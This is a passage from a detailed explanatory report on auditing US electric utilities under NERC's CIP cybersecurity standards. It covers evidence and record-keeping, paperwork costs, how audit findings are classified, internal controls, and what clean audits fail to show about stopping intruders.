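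| A count of the entries kept for a given day and the date of their deletion | Logs existed and lasted for the required time | What the entries contained |
| Dated records of the 15-day reviews, for high-impact systems | Somebody examined a summary or sample on time | Whether the reviewer missed something |

Folkerth suggests using the count of entries and the date of deletion to prove that a utility kept and deleted its logs properly. Daily counts for each device would be even more useful, because a single total for all 1,000 devices would probably hide an interruption in one device's logs. If a server normally produced several thousand entries a day and then none for a week in March 2025, its daily counts would show the interruption long after the logs were deleted.

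An auditor cannot repeat the review from these records. If a reviewer overlooked signs of an intruder in March 2025, auditors in 2027 would have a dated note that the review took place but no log entries to compare with it.

### The dispute over zero tolerance

A utility that performed 99.9% of the 52,660 tasks correctly would still have about 53 lapses. To have an even chance of a perfect record, it would need an error rate of about one in 76,000, assuming that errors occur independently. Large utilities are therefore almost certain to breach some requirement in any three years, and under the early CIP standards every lapse was a potential violation for the region to process. Industry called this "zero tolerance". The law firm Akin Gump's *FERC Accepts Revisions to Cybersecurity Reliability Standards, Orders Further Revisions* describes the approach as particularly onerous for cybersecurity.

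NERC tried to change it in version 5 of the standards, which it filed in January 2013. In 17 requirements, it told utilities to carry out their processes "in a manner that identifies, assesses, and corrects deficiencies". These included those on patches, access and logs, so the wording would have covered every row of the table of instances above.

NERC argued that these were frequent tasks in which a single failure posed a lesser risk. A utility would document its minor lapses and their correction for auditors instead of reporting each one, but would still report serious lapses. NextEra, a large power company, told FERC that one mistake among thousands of correct actions did not necessarily deserve the attention that the law gives to a potential violation.

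FERC had proposed to approve the standards but questioned this wording. A utility might miss a patch evaluation, discover the lapse 20 months later while preparing for an audit, and correct it the week before the auditors arrived. NERC's text set no deadline for finding or fixing a deficiency, so the utility could claim that it had identified, assessed and corrected the problem as required. FERC asked whether auditors could still find a violation then, and how they would treat a utility that kept correcting the same mistake.

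NERC replied that each utility's own process would determine the timing, that auditors would consider timing as one factor, and that not every deficiency would count as a violation. It offered to explain the details in a later filing. The companies that commented disagreed about whether the wording created a new duty to run a self-correction process. The Regional Entity for the Southwest Power Pool, whose staff would have had to audit compliance with the wording, also disliked the zero-defect approach but called NERC's alternative unclear and difficult to audit.

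FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), known as Order No. 791, approved version 5 and directed NERC to remove the wording or propose an equally effective alternative within a year of the order taking effect. FERC objected that the text gave no way to tell a successful system of internal controls from an inadequate one. It also refused to approve the wording before learning what it meant.

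FERC agreed with NERC's aim. It accepted that utilities might not be able to prevent every violation of these requirements and that individual violations probably posed a low risk, though repeated ones could reveal weak controls. It preferred to keep the standards clear enough to enforce and to provide flexibility by letting NERC and the regions decline to pursue low-risk violations.

NERC removed the wording from all 17 requirements, and FERC approved the change in *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016), or Order No. 822. Under NERC's later self-logging programme, a region can let a utility with proven internal controls log minimal-risk lapses for periodic review instead of reporting each one separately.

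NERC's wording would have saved utilities less record-keeping than one might expect, because they would still have needed records to discover that an evaluation was late and to show how they had corrected it. It would mainly have reduced the reports and enforcement cases that follow a minor lapse, and self-logging reduces the same work without changing the standard.

In its 2026 order on virtualisation, FERC raised a similar objection to the phrase "per system capability", which NERC had proposed in 2024. It again accepted the purpose but found the conditions poorly defined. This time, however, it left the wording in the standards and ordered NERC to write criteria for its use.

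### What the paperwork costs

US agencies must estimate the paperwork their rules create, so FERC publishes estimated hours for each change to the CIP standards. FERC staff forecast these hours and did not measure how long utilities spend. The estimates exclude the cost of the security work itself, such as buying equipment or installing patches.

| Date of estimate | Work covered | Companies | Hours per company |
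|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Version 5, for one group with medium- or high-impact facilities | 325 | 816 in each of the first two years, 416 in the third |
| March 2026 | Updating documents for ten of the revised virtualisation standards | 400 | 577 over three years |
| April 2026 | Nine standards, including those on patching, logs and access | 400 | 600 a year |
| April 2026 | CIP-003, on security management, including low-impact systems | 1,579 | About 244 a year |
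| April 2026 | CIP-015, on monitoring inside the network | 400 | 340 a year |

The 577 hours are about 14 weeks of one person's work, which FERC values at $49,045. This work adds no protection, because the virtualisation standards require utilities only to update their compliance documents. The version 5 figure covered only the paperwork beyond what version 4 required, so a utility's full burden was higher.

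In its April notice, FERC (2026) estimated that paperwork for all the CIP standards takes 833,377 hours a year, worth about $64 million. In June, FERC (2026) asked the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews such estimates, to approve 1,073,723 hours, in a request that also covered changes to CIP-002. That is 59% below the previously approved 2,639,597 hours. FERC attributed the drop mainly to removing double counting and a one-time burden for CIP-012, so it does not show that any utility's own work fell by more than half.

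FERC's 600 hours for nine standards look low for the invented utility, which has about 17,550 instances to prove each year. That leaves roughly two minutes for each, even if staff spend no time on the standards' other duties. The figure is plausible only if software produces most of the records or one document covers many devices. A utility whose engineers fill in a form for each server would need far more time.

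Utilities have disputed FERC's cost estimates since version 5. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, surveyed members and estimated a median cost of $200,000 a year to maintain security at a control centre, plus $50,000 for low-impact sites. FERC had estimated less than $64,000 a year for the small companies it expected to face significant costs. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association collected figures from several members and estimated that a company with only low-impact systems would spend about $100,000 to start and $50,000 a year afterwards.

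These figures combine the cost of record-keeping with the cost of protecting the systems, and FERC pointed out that no commenter had separated the two. FERC accepted the public power association's cost figures for 31 small transmission operators but noted that the association had given little support for them. The association said NERC had declined its request to collect data from small utilities.

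FERC estimated implementation and paperwork costs separately for one recent rule, CIP-003-11, which sets new controls for low-impact systems. It expected each of 406 small companies to spend $19,000 to implement the standard and $14,938 on paperwork over three years, so paperwork would make up 44% of the total.

### Whether the records are worth the work

Utilities need complete records partly because an auditor in 2027 cannot observe a patch evaluation done in July 2025, and an engineer's memory of it would be poor evidence. If a utility needed records only for devices it chose itself, it could choose the well-maintained ones. Because it must be ready to produce records for any device, it risks exposure whenever it neglects one, which gives it a reason to maintain even the devices auditors never select.

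The utility itself also needs records to discover that staff missed a cycle, to compare the patches it believes it installed with those actually present, and to work out what happened in an incident. These benefits depend on what the record captures. The tool's success message for patch A was wrong, but listing the installed updates after the restart would have both produced a record and checked whether the patch was in place.

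However, the people who can explain a firewall rule or a mitigation plan are often the same people who maintain the firewall and install the patches, so annotating evidence takes them away from that work. MidAmerican, a utility that supported NERC's wording in 2013, objected that setting deadlines for correction would add another layer of monitoring to routine tasks that were already too burdensome and drew attention away from the most critical risks. The burden is greatest at small utilities, which have fewer specialists to share the work. Automation reduces the work, but it also makes the evidence depend on the tool, and a tool that wrongly records success can do so for every server at once.

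Record-keeping rules can also lead to the same finding for a careful utility and a negligent one. Suppose one utility evaluated its July patches on time but lost the record, while another never evaluated them. Neither can produce the record, so both may be found noncompliant, although only the second left its servers exposed. The careful utility may have other evidence, such as an email to the vendor or proof that staff installed the July patches in August. Those installations would show that somebody had decided the patches applied, but might not prove that the evaluation took place within 35 days.

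## How auditors judge evidence and classify what they find

When a utility has lost a record, auditors must decide whether its remaining evidence is good enough. They use a test from the US government auditing standards, which requires evidence to be appropriate and sufficient to support a conclusion.

Appropriateness concerns the quality of evidence. In a non-binding column for utilities, ReliabilityFirst describes appropriate evidence as relevant, valid and reliable. Suppose auditors want to know whether the server cc-app3 had patch A by 25 August. An installation record for another server is not relevant. The patch-management tool's success message is relevant but not valid, because the server undid the installation when it restarted. A spreadsheet that anyone in the department can edit is less reliable than a list of updates that the server generated in August.

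Evidence is sufficient when there is enough appropriate evidence to support the finding. A large quantity cannot make up for poor quality. If the tool sometimes wrongly records success, a thousand of its success messages would not settle the question about patch A.

Neither test has a formula, so auditors rely on professional judgment. ReliabilityFirst describes this judgment as reasonable care combined with scepticism, which includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. Regions have differed in how they read requirements, and NERC reviews a sample of their audits partly to see whether another party could reasonably reach the same conclusions.

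### Which evidence counts for more

The government standards generally treat what auditors examine directly as more reliable than what they learn indirectly, though they do not give each kind of evidence a fixed rank. The table applies that principle to the rule that a utility must keep security logs for 90 days, listing the weakest evidence first.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
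| Statement in an interview | An engineer tells the auditors that the server keeps its logs for 120 days | The engineer may be mistaken or have an interest in the answer |
| Document | The written procedure sets 120 days | It records what should happen |
| System-generated record | An export of the server's log settings | It depends on the tool and on whoever ran the export |
| Direct observation | The engineer opens the settings while the auditors watch | It covers one server on one day |
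| Repeating the check | The auditors search the stored logs themselves for the oldest entry | It works only on data that still exist |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. If auditors want to know how the server was set in July 2026, an export from that month is better evidence than anything they can observe in March 2027. Interviews are weak proof, but they can show auditors where to look. An engineer might mention that the team replaced the log server last spring, which would lead the auditors to ask what happened to the old logs.

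### Interviews and work on live systems

Interviews and site visits take up most of the on-site part of an audit. The audit team has a leader and one or more sub-teams, each responsible for certain requirements. In each sub-team, one person leads the review and another documents it and coordinates further requests for evidence. Staff from FERC, NERC or other regions may observe, but ReliabilityFirst says they do not influence the findings.

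ReliabilityFirst tells utilities that interviews are conversations and not testimony. It expects the utility's staff to:

- describe how they follow each security process
- show how the process protects the systems and meets the requirement
- show which internal controls keep the process consistent
- explain how the evidence demonstrates that they performed it without exception

In a live demonstration of cc-app3, the engineer could open the account list, the log settings, the installed updates and the firewall rule that lets the vendor in. An auditor can then compare each screen with the narrative in the worksheet.

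Suppose the narrative gives a log retention period of 120 days, but the live setting deletes entries after 30. The auditors should not assume a breach, because the server may also send its logs to a central system that keeps them for 120 days. They would ask the engineer to retrieve an entry from 90 days earlier. If he can, the narrative was incomplete but the utility kept its logs. If no other copy exists, the auditors would give the configuration more weight than the narrative and ask for change records to find out when the setting changed and which other servers share it.

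A utility can also fall short when its practice meets the requirement but its written procedure does not. For example, a server might keep logs for 120 days, which is long enough, while the procedure asks for only 60.

According to ReliabilityFirst, an audit team's main purpose is to find the utility compliant. The team helps the utility demonstrate compliance if needed, and makes a finding only when this joint effort fails. That approach protects a utility whose files are merely badly organised. It is also in tension with scepticism, because an auditor helping to look for supporting records has less reason to look for contrary ones.

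### The possible outcomes

At the exit briefing the utility hears the preliminary results. The definitions of the four kinds of finding in the table are ReliabilityFirst's.

| Outcome | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | The evidence gave the auditors reasonable assurance of compliance | The report records the result |
| Potential noncompliance | The auditors could not obtain reasonable assurance of compliance | Regional management and enforcement staff review it; if they uphold it, the utility enters enforcement and mitigation |
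| Area of concern | Compliance may not be sustainable, or may not protect the systems adequately | No enforcement case; the region can adjust its future monitoring |
| Recommendation | The auditors suggest an improvement | The utility can decide whether to adopt it |
| Positive observation | The utility does something particularly well | Feedback only |

Auditors can record potential noncompliance if a utility could not give them reasonable assurance that it complied, even if they cannot prove that it broke a rule. They can record an area of concern when they find a weakness but have no breach to report. For example, they might do this if a utility evaluated every patch on time but relied on one employee's memory to do so.

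Enforcement staff then decide how to resolve each case they uphold. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) describes two streamlined methods, the "compliance exception" for cases that posed minimal risk to the grid and "find, fix, track" for cases that posed minimal or moderate risk. More serious cases lead to a notice of penalty, either a short spreadsheet version or a full one. NERC and FERC staff review a sample of the streamlined cases each year.

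### Risk factors and severity levels

NERC assigns each requirement a violation risk factor of lower, medium or high before anyone breaches it. In CIP-004-6, for example, the factor was lower for security training and medium for background checks. The factor for patching in CIP-007-6 is medium, whichever server is involved.

The violation severity level depends on what the utility did. For a late patch evaluation, CIP-007-6 sets the level by the number of days since the previous evaluation.

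| Days since the last evaluation | Severity level |
|---|---|
| More than 35 but less than 50 | Lower |
| 50 to 64 | Moderate |
| 65 or more | High |

A utility that evaluated its patches on 21 July and not again until 15 September would have gone 56 days between evaluations, a moderate violation. The level would be the same whether the patches that arrived in the meantime fixed a trivial flaw or one that attackers were already using.

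The fourth level, severe, applies to a utility that has not documented or implemented a patching process with the required contents. A utility whose engineers install every patch promptly but have no written process could receive a more severe level than one that was a month late. The levels are a poor guide to danger because they measure how far a utility fell short of the requirement.

Enforcement staff assess the actual risk separately. NPCC (2022), the Regional Entity for the Northeast, wrote guides for its enforcement staff listing risk criteria for each part of several standards. For an access revocation, the criteria include whether the person left on good terms, what access remained, and whether the utility had taken back the badge and laptop.

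NPCC's guides also grade actual harm in four tiers. Tier 0 means no observed impact, so a server that went unpatched for a year would fall there if nobody saw any effect. Tier 1 covers minor impacts, including losing the ability to monitor for cyber intrusions. Tier 2 covers events such as equipment damage or the loss of more than half of an operator's visibility or control for over 30 minutes. Tier 3 means the violation caused or contributed to a major disturbance on the grid.

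### A revocation on time, with the log lost

For the control-systems engineer who left on Friday 14 August 2026, the utility had until 4 p.m. on Saturday to end his remote access and unescorted entry. Suppose an administrator ended both at 9 a.m. that day. In October a storage failure destroyed the only log of the change, and in December the auditors select the engineer for their sample. The utility still has:

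- the personnel department's notice, sent to the administrator at 4.05 p.m. on Friday
- a work ticket that the administrator closed on Monday morning, with the note "access removed Saturday"
- the current account list, on which the engineer's account is disabled
- the administrator, who remembers doing the work

The utility can argue that Part 5.1 of CIP-004 requires it to remove access within 24 hours, which it did. NPCC's guide to that part, written for the version then in force, lists three ways to be noncompliant: lacking a revocation programme, failing to implement a process that starts removal upon termination, and failing to complete removal within 24 hours. The list does not include losing a log. Standards give examples of evidence without requiring any particular kind, and here several pieces of evidence are consistent. The administrator did the work himself, and his written note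 dates from months before the auditors asked about it.

An auditor can answer that none of the surviving evidence shows when the account was disabled. The account list proves only that someone disabled it. The notice proves that the administrator could have acted on Saturday. The ticket dates from after the deadline, and an administrator who forgot until Monday might have written the same note. His statement comes from the person who would be responsible for the lapse. Records of on-time removals for everyone else who left would show that the process usually works, but they would not be evidence about this departure. The utility also cannot rely on the 90-day limit for security logs, because it must keep evidence of compliance for three years.

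The lost log is not itself a breach of Part 5.1, but the rules favour the auditor here because the utility has to prove compliance and the only direct evidence of the time is the word of one interested person. An auditor could reasonably find that this falls short of reasonable assurance and record potential noncompliance. Another might accept the ticket as sufficient, since the judgment is close and the note was written before any dispute.

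More evidence could change the result. A backup of the account list from noon on Saturday showing the engineer's account disabled would prove that his remote access had been removed. The utility would need separate evidence for the badge system. With both, the auditors could accept that the utility complied and record its weak log storage as an area of concern.

A receipt showing that a guard collected the engineer's badge and laptop on Friday would be more contentious. Part 5.1 concerns the person's *ability* to gain access, and under its text, removing that ability may differ from disabling or deleting access rights. The utility could argue that the engineer could not enter without his badge or connect without his laptop. But NPCC's guide treats a returned badge or laptop as limiting the use of remaining access, so it lists this under risk, not compliance. The utility's argument would be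 strong if remote access worked only from that laptop, but weak if a password was enough from any computer.

Even if enforcement staff upheld the finding, the consequence would probably be small. If the engineer left on good terms, the utility had his badge and laptop, and nobody had used his account, staff could well judge the risk minimal and resolve the case as a compliance exception.

### Evaluating internal controls

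The missing proof could have come from a control the standard does not require. Suppose the utility's software compared the lists of departed staff and active accounts every day at noon and stored each result. Saturday's report would have shown, four hours before the deadline, that the engineer's account was disabled. If the administrator had forgotten to disable it, the utility could have seen this in the same report while there was still time to act.

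NERC's *ERO Enterprise Guide for Internal Controls* (2017) has regional staff evaluate such a control in two steps. They first ask whether its design could achieve its objective if the control worked as intended. A daily comparison could prevent most late revocations because it would normally flag an active account within the 24 hours, while a weekly one could detect many of them only after the deadline. If the design cannot achieve the objective, staff may decide not to examine the control further.

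They then consider implementation, meaning whether the control operates as designed and whether the person responsible has the authority and competence to carry it out. The control would fail this step if its alert went to a clerk who cannot disable accounts. Staff may inspect records, ask questions, watch the control operate or test it directly. They may also do a walkthrough, tracing a process from beginning to end. Here, they could follow one employee's departure through the personnel notice, the noon report and the disabled account.

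A utility may ask the region to rely on a review by the utility's internal auditors or an outside specialist. Regional staff can check whether the reviewers were independent and competent. NERC also expects regions to re-examine controls after significant changes such as a merger, after which one comparison could draw on data from two personnel systems.

NERC's guide uses patching to explain which controls deserve attention first. If a utility doesn't learn that a patch exists, every later step could fail too, so an automatic notice of new patches may be a "key" control. NERC accepts that reasonable people might disagree about which controls are key.

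Auditors can find a utility noncompliant only if it has breached a requirement, so weak controls alone are not enough. Auditors can still respond to a weak control by testing more records or recording an area of concern. To judge how serious a weakness is, they may consider how likely it is to lead to a violation, whether another control would catch the error, and whether several small weaknesses together amount to a serious one.

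This adds to a sample of records by showing how a utility finds its own lapses, including lapses on devices outside the sample. A control that has detected and corrected many errors can be more convincing than one that has never reported any, because a control that reports no errors may not be working.

The 2017 guide, which NERC has since reissued, let each region choose between a simple verdict of effective or ineffective and a graded one. Texas RE (2025) told utilities that a task force of NERC and all six regions was working on a common approach and planned to update the guide, the auditors' handbook and auditor training. *NERC Task Force Members Talk Internal Controls Improvements* (RTO Insider, 2025) reported on the task force's plans for auditing controls across the whole system. WECC has given utilities a five-level scale for assessing their own controls, ranging from limited or absent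 controls to a focus on continuous improvement.

### How many findings, and who makes them

NERC and the regions received 863 reports of possible noncompliance in the United States in the first half of 2025, across all reliability standards. The CIP standards reported most often were CIP-007 on system security, CIP-010 on configuration changes and CIP-004 on personnel. For the whole year, five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). PRC-005, the most-reported standard on operating and planning the grid, accounted for 89.

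The CIP total combines five standards, which include tasks that staff repeat thousands of times, and NERC expects more violations where a standard covers frequent actions. These numbers therefore do not mean that utilities are nine times worse at cybersecurity than at maintaining relays.

Utilities' own detective controls identified nearly 80% of the 863 cases in the first half of 2025. Audits, spot checks and all other methods together found the rest, so audits found at most about 180. Audits may still have prompted some of the utilities' own discoveries, because a utility that expects an audit has a reason to search its records and report what it finds before the auditors arrive.

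NERC regards a high volume of self-reports as a sign of good detective controls, but the number could also rise because utilities were making more mistakes. In the west, self-reports under the CIP standards rose 50% in four years, with upward trends in patching and physical security, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). WECC names several influences on the numbers, including stronger controls, new versions of standards, and problems in a compliance programme shared by several related companies. Auditors cannot separate these causes from the count alone. They could learn more by comparing a utility's self-reports with a random sample of its records, to see whether its controls had missed any lapses.

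Fewer than 10% of the cases that NERC and the regions processed in that half-year posed a moderate or serious risk. CIP-007 had the most moderate-risk cases of any CIP standard. Over the previous five years, utilities completed about 80% of their corrective work within six months of reporting a problem. NERC has also assigned causes to 1,800 cases. More than 40% of the root causes fell into two categories: preventive controls that did not work, and missing or deficient policies or procedures.

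## What the evidence shows and misses about stopping an intruder

When auditors find no potential noncompliance, they have reasonable assurance that the utility met the requirements in scope during the audit period. A board member or regulator may want to go further and conclude that the utility would stop an intruder. That conclusion depends on four more claims:

- The controls that the standards require block attacks.
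- The records show that those controls ran.
- The devices and dates that the auditors sampled represent the ones they did not.
- The audit period represents the present.

All four claims have to be true. Someone who is 90% confident in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 66% confident in the conclusion.

### The audits that FERC leads

Much of the public evidence on these claims comes from FERC's anonymised staff reports on the CIP audits it leads. The 2025 report describes a method much like a regional audit's, with data requests, interviews, demonstrations, site visits and some sampling, but no attempt to break in.

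A separate FERC office, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Security, identifies and shares best practices against advanced threats. Staff on the 2025 audits consulted it about the voluntary practices they recommended, but it took no part in the audits.

FERC's main audit finding has hardly changed in years. FERC reported that most of the security processes it examined in fiscal year 2021 met the mandatory requirements. It repeated this in 2023, in *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) and in its 2025 report. According to Ampyx Cyber, the latest report, which FERC staff released on 13 October 2026, reaches the same conclusion. The reports' specific lessons are more informative than this overall finding. The 2025 report covers "several" utilities and gives no figure for "most", so it cannot show how common breaches of the requirements are or whether they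 are becoming rarer.

| FERC staff report | Lessons include |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Rate control centres at one site as a single control centre, even if the utility has separated them logically |
| October 2025 | Count small generators on distribution lines when rating a control centre; supervise contractors who do compliance work; consider the compliance risk of cloud services |
| October 2026 | Register new generation on time; rate shared control points by everything they control; manage the access that AI tools have to protected systems and information |

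In each of the three reports, at least one utility misjudged which systems the rules covered or how strictly they applied. In 2017, FERC staff explained how to count generation for a control centre's rating, but eight years later they found utilities leaving small generators out. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* summarises other lessons from the series, including reviewing firewall rules regularly, using strong encryption for remote access, and protecting equipment that has reached the end of its life.

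### Whether the controls would stop an attack

Many CIP requirements close a route that intruders use. A firewall that allows only traffic with a documented reason leaves fewer ways in. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful. Removing a departed engineer's access stops him, or anyone with his password, from logging in.

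But the requirements set a minimum, and a utility can meet it while its systems remain exposed. In the patching example, the utility breached no requirement, and every record for the server cc-app3 from July to September 2026 was on time. Staff found on 21 July that patch A applied and installed patch C on 14 November. On 104 of the 116 days between those dates, the server lacked at least one patch that staff knew it needed. On 17 September, the utility turned off the service that patch C would have fixed. Even if that removed the danger from the flaw, the server was still exposed to a known flaw on 71 days.

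The table follows an intrusion from beginning to end. An intruder may skip a stage or repeat one.

| Stage | CIP requirements that bear on it | What auditors see | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | CIP-005 R1, on network perimeters; CIP-007 R2, on patches | Firewall rules with a reason for each; patch records for sampled devices | Whether an attacker could misuse a route that the utility needs to keep open, or a flaw that has no patch |
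| Use of stolen credentials | CIP-005 R2, on remote access; CIP-004 R5, on removing access; CIP-007 R5, on passwords | Authentication settings, account lists and times of removal | Whether a thief could trick a current employee into approving a log-in |
| Movement | CIP-005 R1; CIP-007 R1, on closing unneeded ports; CIP-015, from October 2028 | Network diagrams and lists of open ports | How many machines an intruder could reach from one inside the perimeter |
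| Staying hidden | CIP-007 R4, on logs and alerts; CIP-010 R2, on detecting configuration changes in high-impact systems; CIP-015 | Log settings, alerts and dated reviews | Whether staff would recognise an intruder who uses a valid account and ordinary administrative tools |
| Effect | CIP-008, on incident response; CIP-009, on recovery | Exercise records, backups and restoration tests | Whether operators could keep the grid stable while an attacker controlled some of their equipment |

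US agencies warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of energy companies and other critical infrastructure. They said the group relied on valid accounts and built-in tools, and in some cases kept its access for at least five years.

The logging rules offer limited protection against that approach. CIP-007 requires utilities to log both successful and failed log-ins, but it always requires alerts only for detected malicious code and logging failures. The utility decides which other events need an alert. If an intruder logged in to cc-app3 with an engineer's password and a valid code, the server would record an ordinary log-in. The utility might never look at it, because CIP-007 requires log reviews every 15 days only for high-impact systems, and this server is rated medium. Auditors could still find the logs complete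 and the alerts correctly configured.

FERC's recent rules show where it thought the older controls fell short. *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the network perimeter as a first layer of defence against network-based attacks. CIP-015-1 adds monitoring of traffic inside the perimeter for all high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems reachable over a network from outside it. According to MRO (2026), FERC approved the standard in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend the monitoring to access control systems outside the perimeter. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that FERC approved a revised version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026.

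Until the first compliance date in October 2028, a utility can have a clean audit without monitoring this traffic. The gap lasts longer at low-impact sites, where utilities have until July 2029 to comply with CIP-003-11. That standard will add intrusion detection and password protections for remote users, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

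A clean audit also does not show whether a utility has followed the voluntary practices that FERC staff recommend, because auditors cannot record a violation when a utility ignores them.

### Vulnerability assessments and response exercises

The CIP standards now in force do not require a utility to have testers try to break through its defences. The closest requirements are for vulnerability assessments and incident response exercises, which utilities must carry out at fixed intervals.

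Requirement R3 of CIP-010-4 covers vulnerability assessments.

| Part | Duty | Interval | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Conduct a paper or active vulnerability assessment | At least every 15 calendar months | High and medium impact |
| 3.2 | Conduct an active assessment in a test environment that models the real system, or carefully on the real system | At least every 36 calendar months, where technically feasible | High impact |
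| 3.3 | Conduct an active assessment of a new device | Before adding it to the real system, with exceptions for emergencies and like-for-like replacements | High impact |
| 3.4 | Document the results and a plan for dealing with the weaknesses, including a planned completion date and the status of the work | After each assessment | High and medium impact |

In a paper assessment, staff review documents and settings. They might check that every open port has a reason, that no default passwords remain, and that the diagram shows every connection through the perimeter. In an active assessment, they use tools that send traffic over the network to find devices, open ports and known vulnerabilities.

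A paper assessment that starts from the utility's own diagram could miss the forgotten management controller at 10.20.4.117, which a scan would probably find. Because cc-app3 is at a medium-impact control centre, the utility never has to run an active assessment there. It could complete and document two or three paper assessments in a three-year audit period and still not know that the controller exists.

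Auditors check that the utility conducted the assessment on time, recorded the results and wrote a plan to fix any weaknesses. They can also ask whether staff are following the plan. But the standard sets no deadline for fixing a weakness, so the utility chooses its own completion date. A plan to fix a weakness in 18 months can meet the requirement.

Even a thorough active assessment can miss how dangerous several weaknesses are together, because a scanner usually reports them one at a time. For the server cc-app3, it might report a missing patch and an open remote-access service as two moderate problems. An attacker could combine them with a shared administrator password, which the scanner would have no reason to flag, to take control of the server and reach others from it.

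A utility can also learn little from an assessment that an outside firm does for it. FERC describes one utility that hired a firm to scan its systems, review the results and decide which weaknesses to fix first. The utility's own staff took no part in the analysis or the choice of priorities. FERC staff recommended that the utility and the firm meet regularly and make decisions together, so that the plan for fixing weaknesses would match the utility's operations and the risks it was willing to accept.

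#### Incident response exercises

CIP-008-6 requires utilities to test their response plans for high- and medium-impact systems at least every 15 calendar months. A utility can do this in any of three ways:

- by responding to a real incident that it had to report
- by holding a paper drill or tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident
- by holding an operational exercise, in which they carry out some of the response

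Within 90 days of the test, the utility must document any lessons, update the plan accordingly, and tell the people with a role in it about the changes. Auditors can ask for the scenario, the list of participants, the notes and the revised plan.

A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody has a key vendor's phone number, or that two managers each expect the other to decide whether to disconnect the control centre. It reveals little about detection, because the organiser begins by telling everyone that an incident has happened. Staff might perform well in every exercise while an intruder used cc-app3 unnoticed for six months.

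CIP-009 has a more demanding test for high-impact systems. At least every 36 months, the utility must practise its recovery plan in an environment that represents the real one, unless it has recovered from an actual incident. This can show that staff are able to rebuild a failed server from a backup, but not necessarily that they would notice if an intruder had altered the backup.

Utilities can hire people to attack their systems, and some of that work could support an active vulnerability assessment. But an auditor could not find a utility noncompliant just because it had never hired anyone to do this.

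### Whether the records show that the controls ran

Some of the clearest evidence comes from work that utilities gave to contractors. FERC's 2025 report describes a utility that hired a firm to make sure all its firewall rules were current and necessary. The firm did not finish, and the firewall continued to allow unnecessary traffic in and out. The utility had no control that would have alerted it. In another case, a vendor missed the test that CIP-006 requires every 24 months for a physical access system, and the utility did not find out in time. A third utility had contracted out most of its compliance programme without checking that the contractor was doing the work.

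These cases support the use of records. In the firewall case, the auditors followed up on an unfinished task and found an exposure that an intruder might have used. The cases also show how a utility can believe a control is running when it is not. If the firm had marked every rule as "reviewed" without examining any, the file would have looked complete. Auditors could still have found the problem by asking why a rule existed, but only for the rules they chose to question.

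Evidence of a violation can also mislead, because a utility can breach the CIP standards while using a service that works. The standards predate cloud services and make no provision for them. FERC staff found vendors claiming that their cloud services complied with the standards. The services did restrict entry to secured areas, as CIP-006 requires, but the vendors could not demonstrate compliance with others, including CIP-004 and CIP-010. A cloud provider may not let a utility see its employees' background checks or how its computers are configured. FERC also thinks a provider is unlikely to allow an active vulnerability assessment.

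FERC described a utility that used a cloud provider for multi-factor authentication, a defense against stolen credentials, on remote log-ins to devices inside its perimeter. The utility had no documented agreement with the provider about responsibilities or security controls, and it could not demonstrate compliance with CIP-004 or CIP-010. It lacked the evidence to rule out weaknesses at the provider, but the finding does not establish that an intruder could have bypassed the authentication.

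### Whether the sample represents the rest

Auditors draw their samples from the utility's own lists, and the 2026 FERC audits found power plants that were missing from those lists. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors found multiple cases in which new solar, wind or battery plants were selling power and were large enough to be part of the bulk electric system, but their owners had not assessed the plants' computers under CIP-002. Some owners had not yet registered with NERC, while others had registered for existing plants but had not included the new ones.

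The owners misunderstood, or did not know, when they had to register. NERC expects a company that builds in phases to register when the phases in commercial operation together cross the threshold, which for most such plants is 75 MVA. A solar farm built in five 50 MVA phases, for example, crosses it when the second phase begins commercial operation, bringing the total to 100 MVA. Several owners told the auditors they had planned to wait until every phase was complete. One operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering.

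An audit of the company's older plants that year could have used a random sample and found no violations, even though nobody had checked the new plant's systems. NERC allows no grace period after registration because it expects a company's generation to comply fully from the effective date.

The other ratings problem in the 2026 report is harder for a single audit to catch. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two arrangements in which one control centre monitored and controlled generation for several registered operators. The control centre belonged to an unregistered parent company in one case and to a shared contractor in the other. Together, the generators met the criteria for a medium rating, but each operator rated its own systems low, and none of their procedures considered the combined generation.

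Suppose four operators each have 500 MW of generation and one contractor controls all of it. Each operator is well below the 1,500 MW threshold, so separate audits could each find a low rating that looks correct. An intruder who took over the contractor's control centre would control 2,000 MW. To see this risk, auditors would have to ask each operator who else could control its plants, then add up the capacity across companies. In March 2026 FERC approved CIP-002-8 along with a revised definition of "control center". T&D World reports that the revised definition should help utilities identify high-risk assets, but the standard does not take effect until July 2028.

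Even when the list is complete, a sample of 29 will usually miss a single neglected device.

### Whether the past represents the present

In the hypothetical audit that opens on 1 March 2027, the auditors examine records from July to September 2026. The last patch evaluation in the sample is dated 25 September, and the utility receives the final report almost nine months later, on 23 June 2027. If the next audit is three years away, people may still be relying on the report in 2030.

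A utility that has evaluated its patches on time for three years will probably keep doing so, because its trained staff, working software and a procedure that people follow are unlikely to disappear in a month. This prediction is least reliable after a change, such as a merger, a new control system or the departure of the only engineer who understood the firewall. Regions can also carry out a spot check if they learn of a problem.

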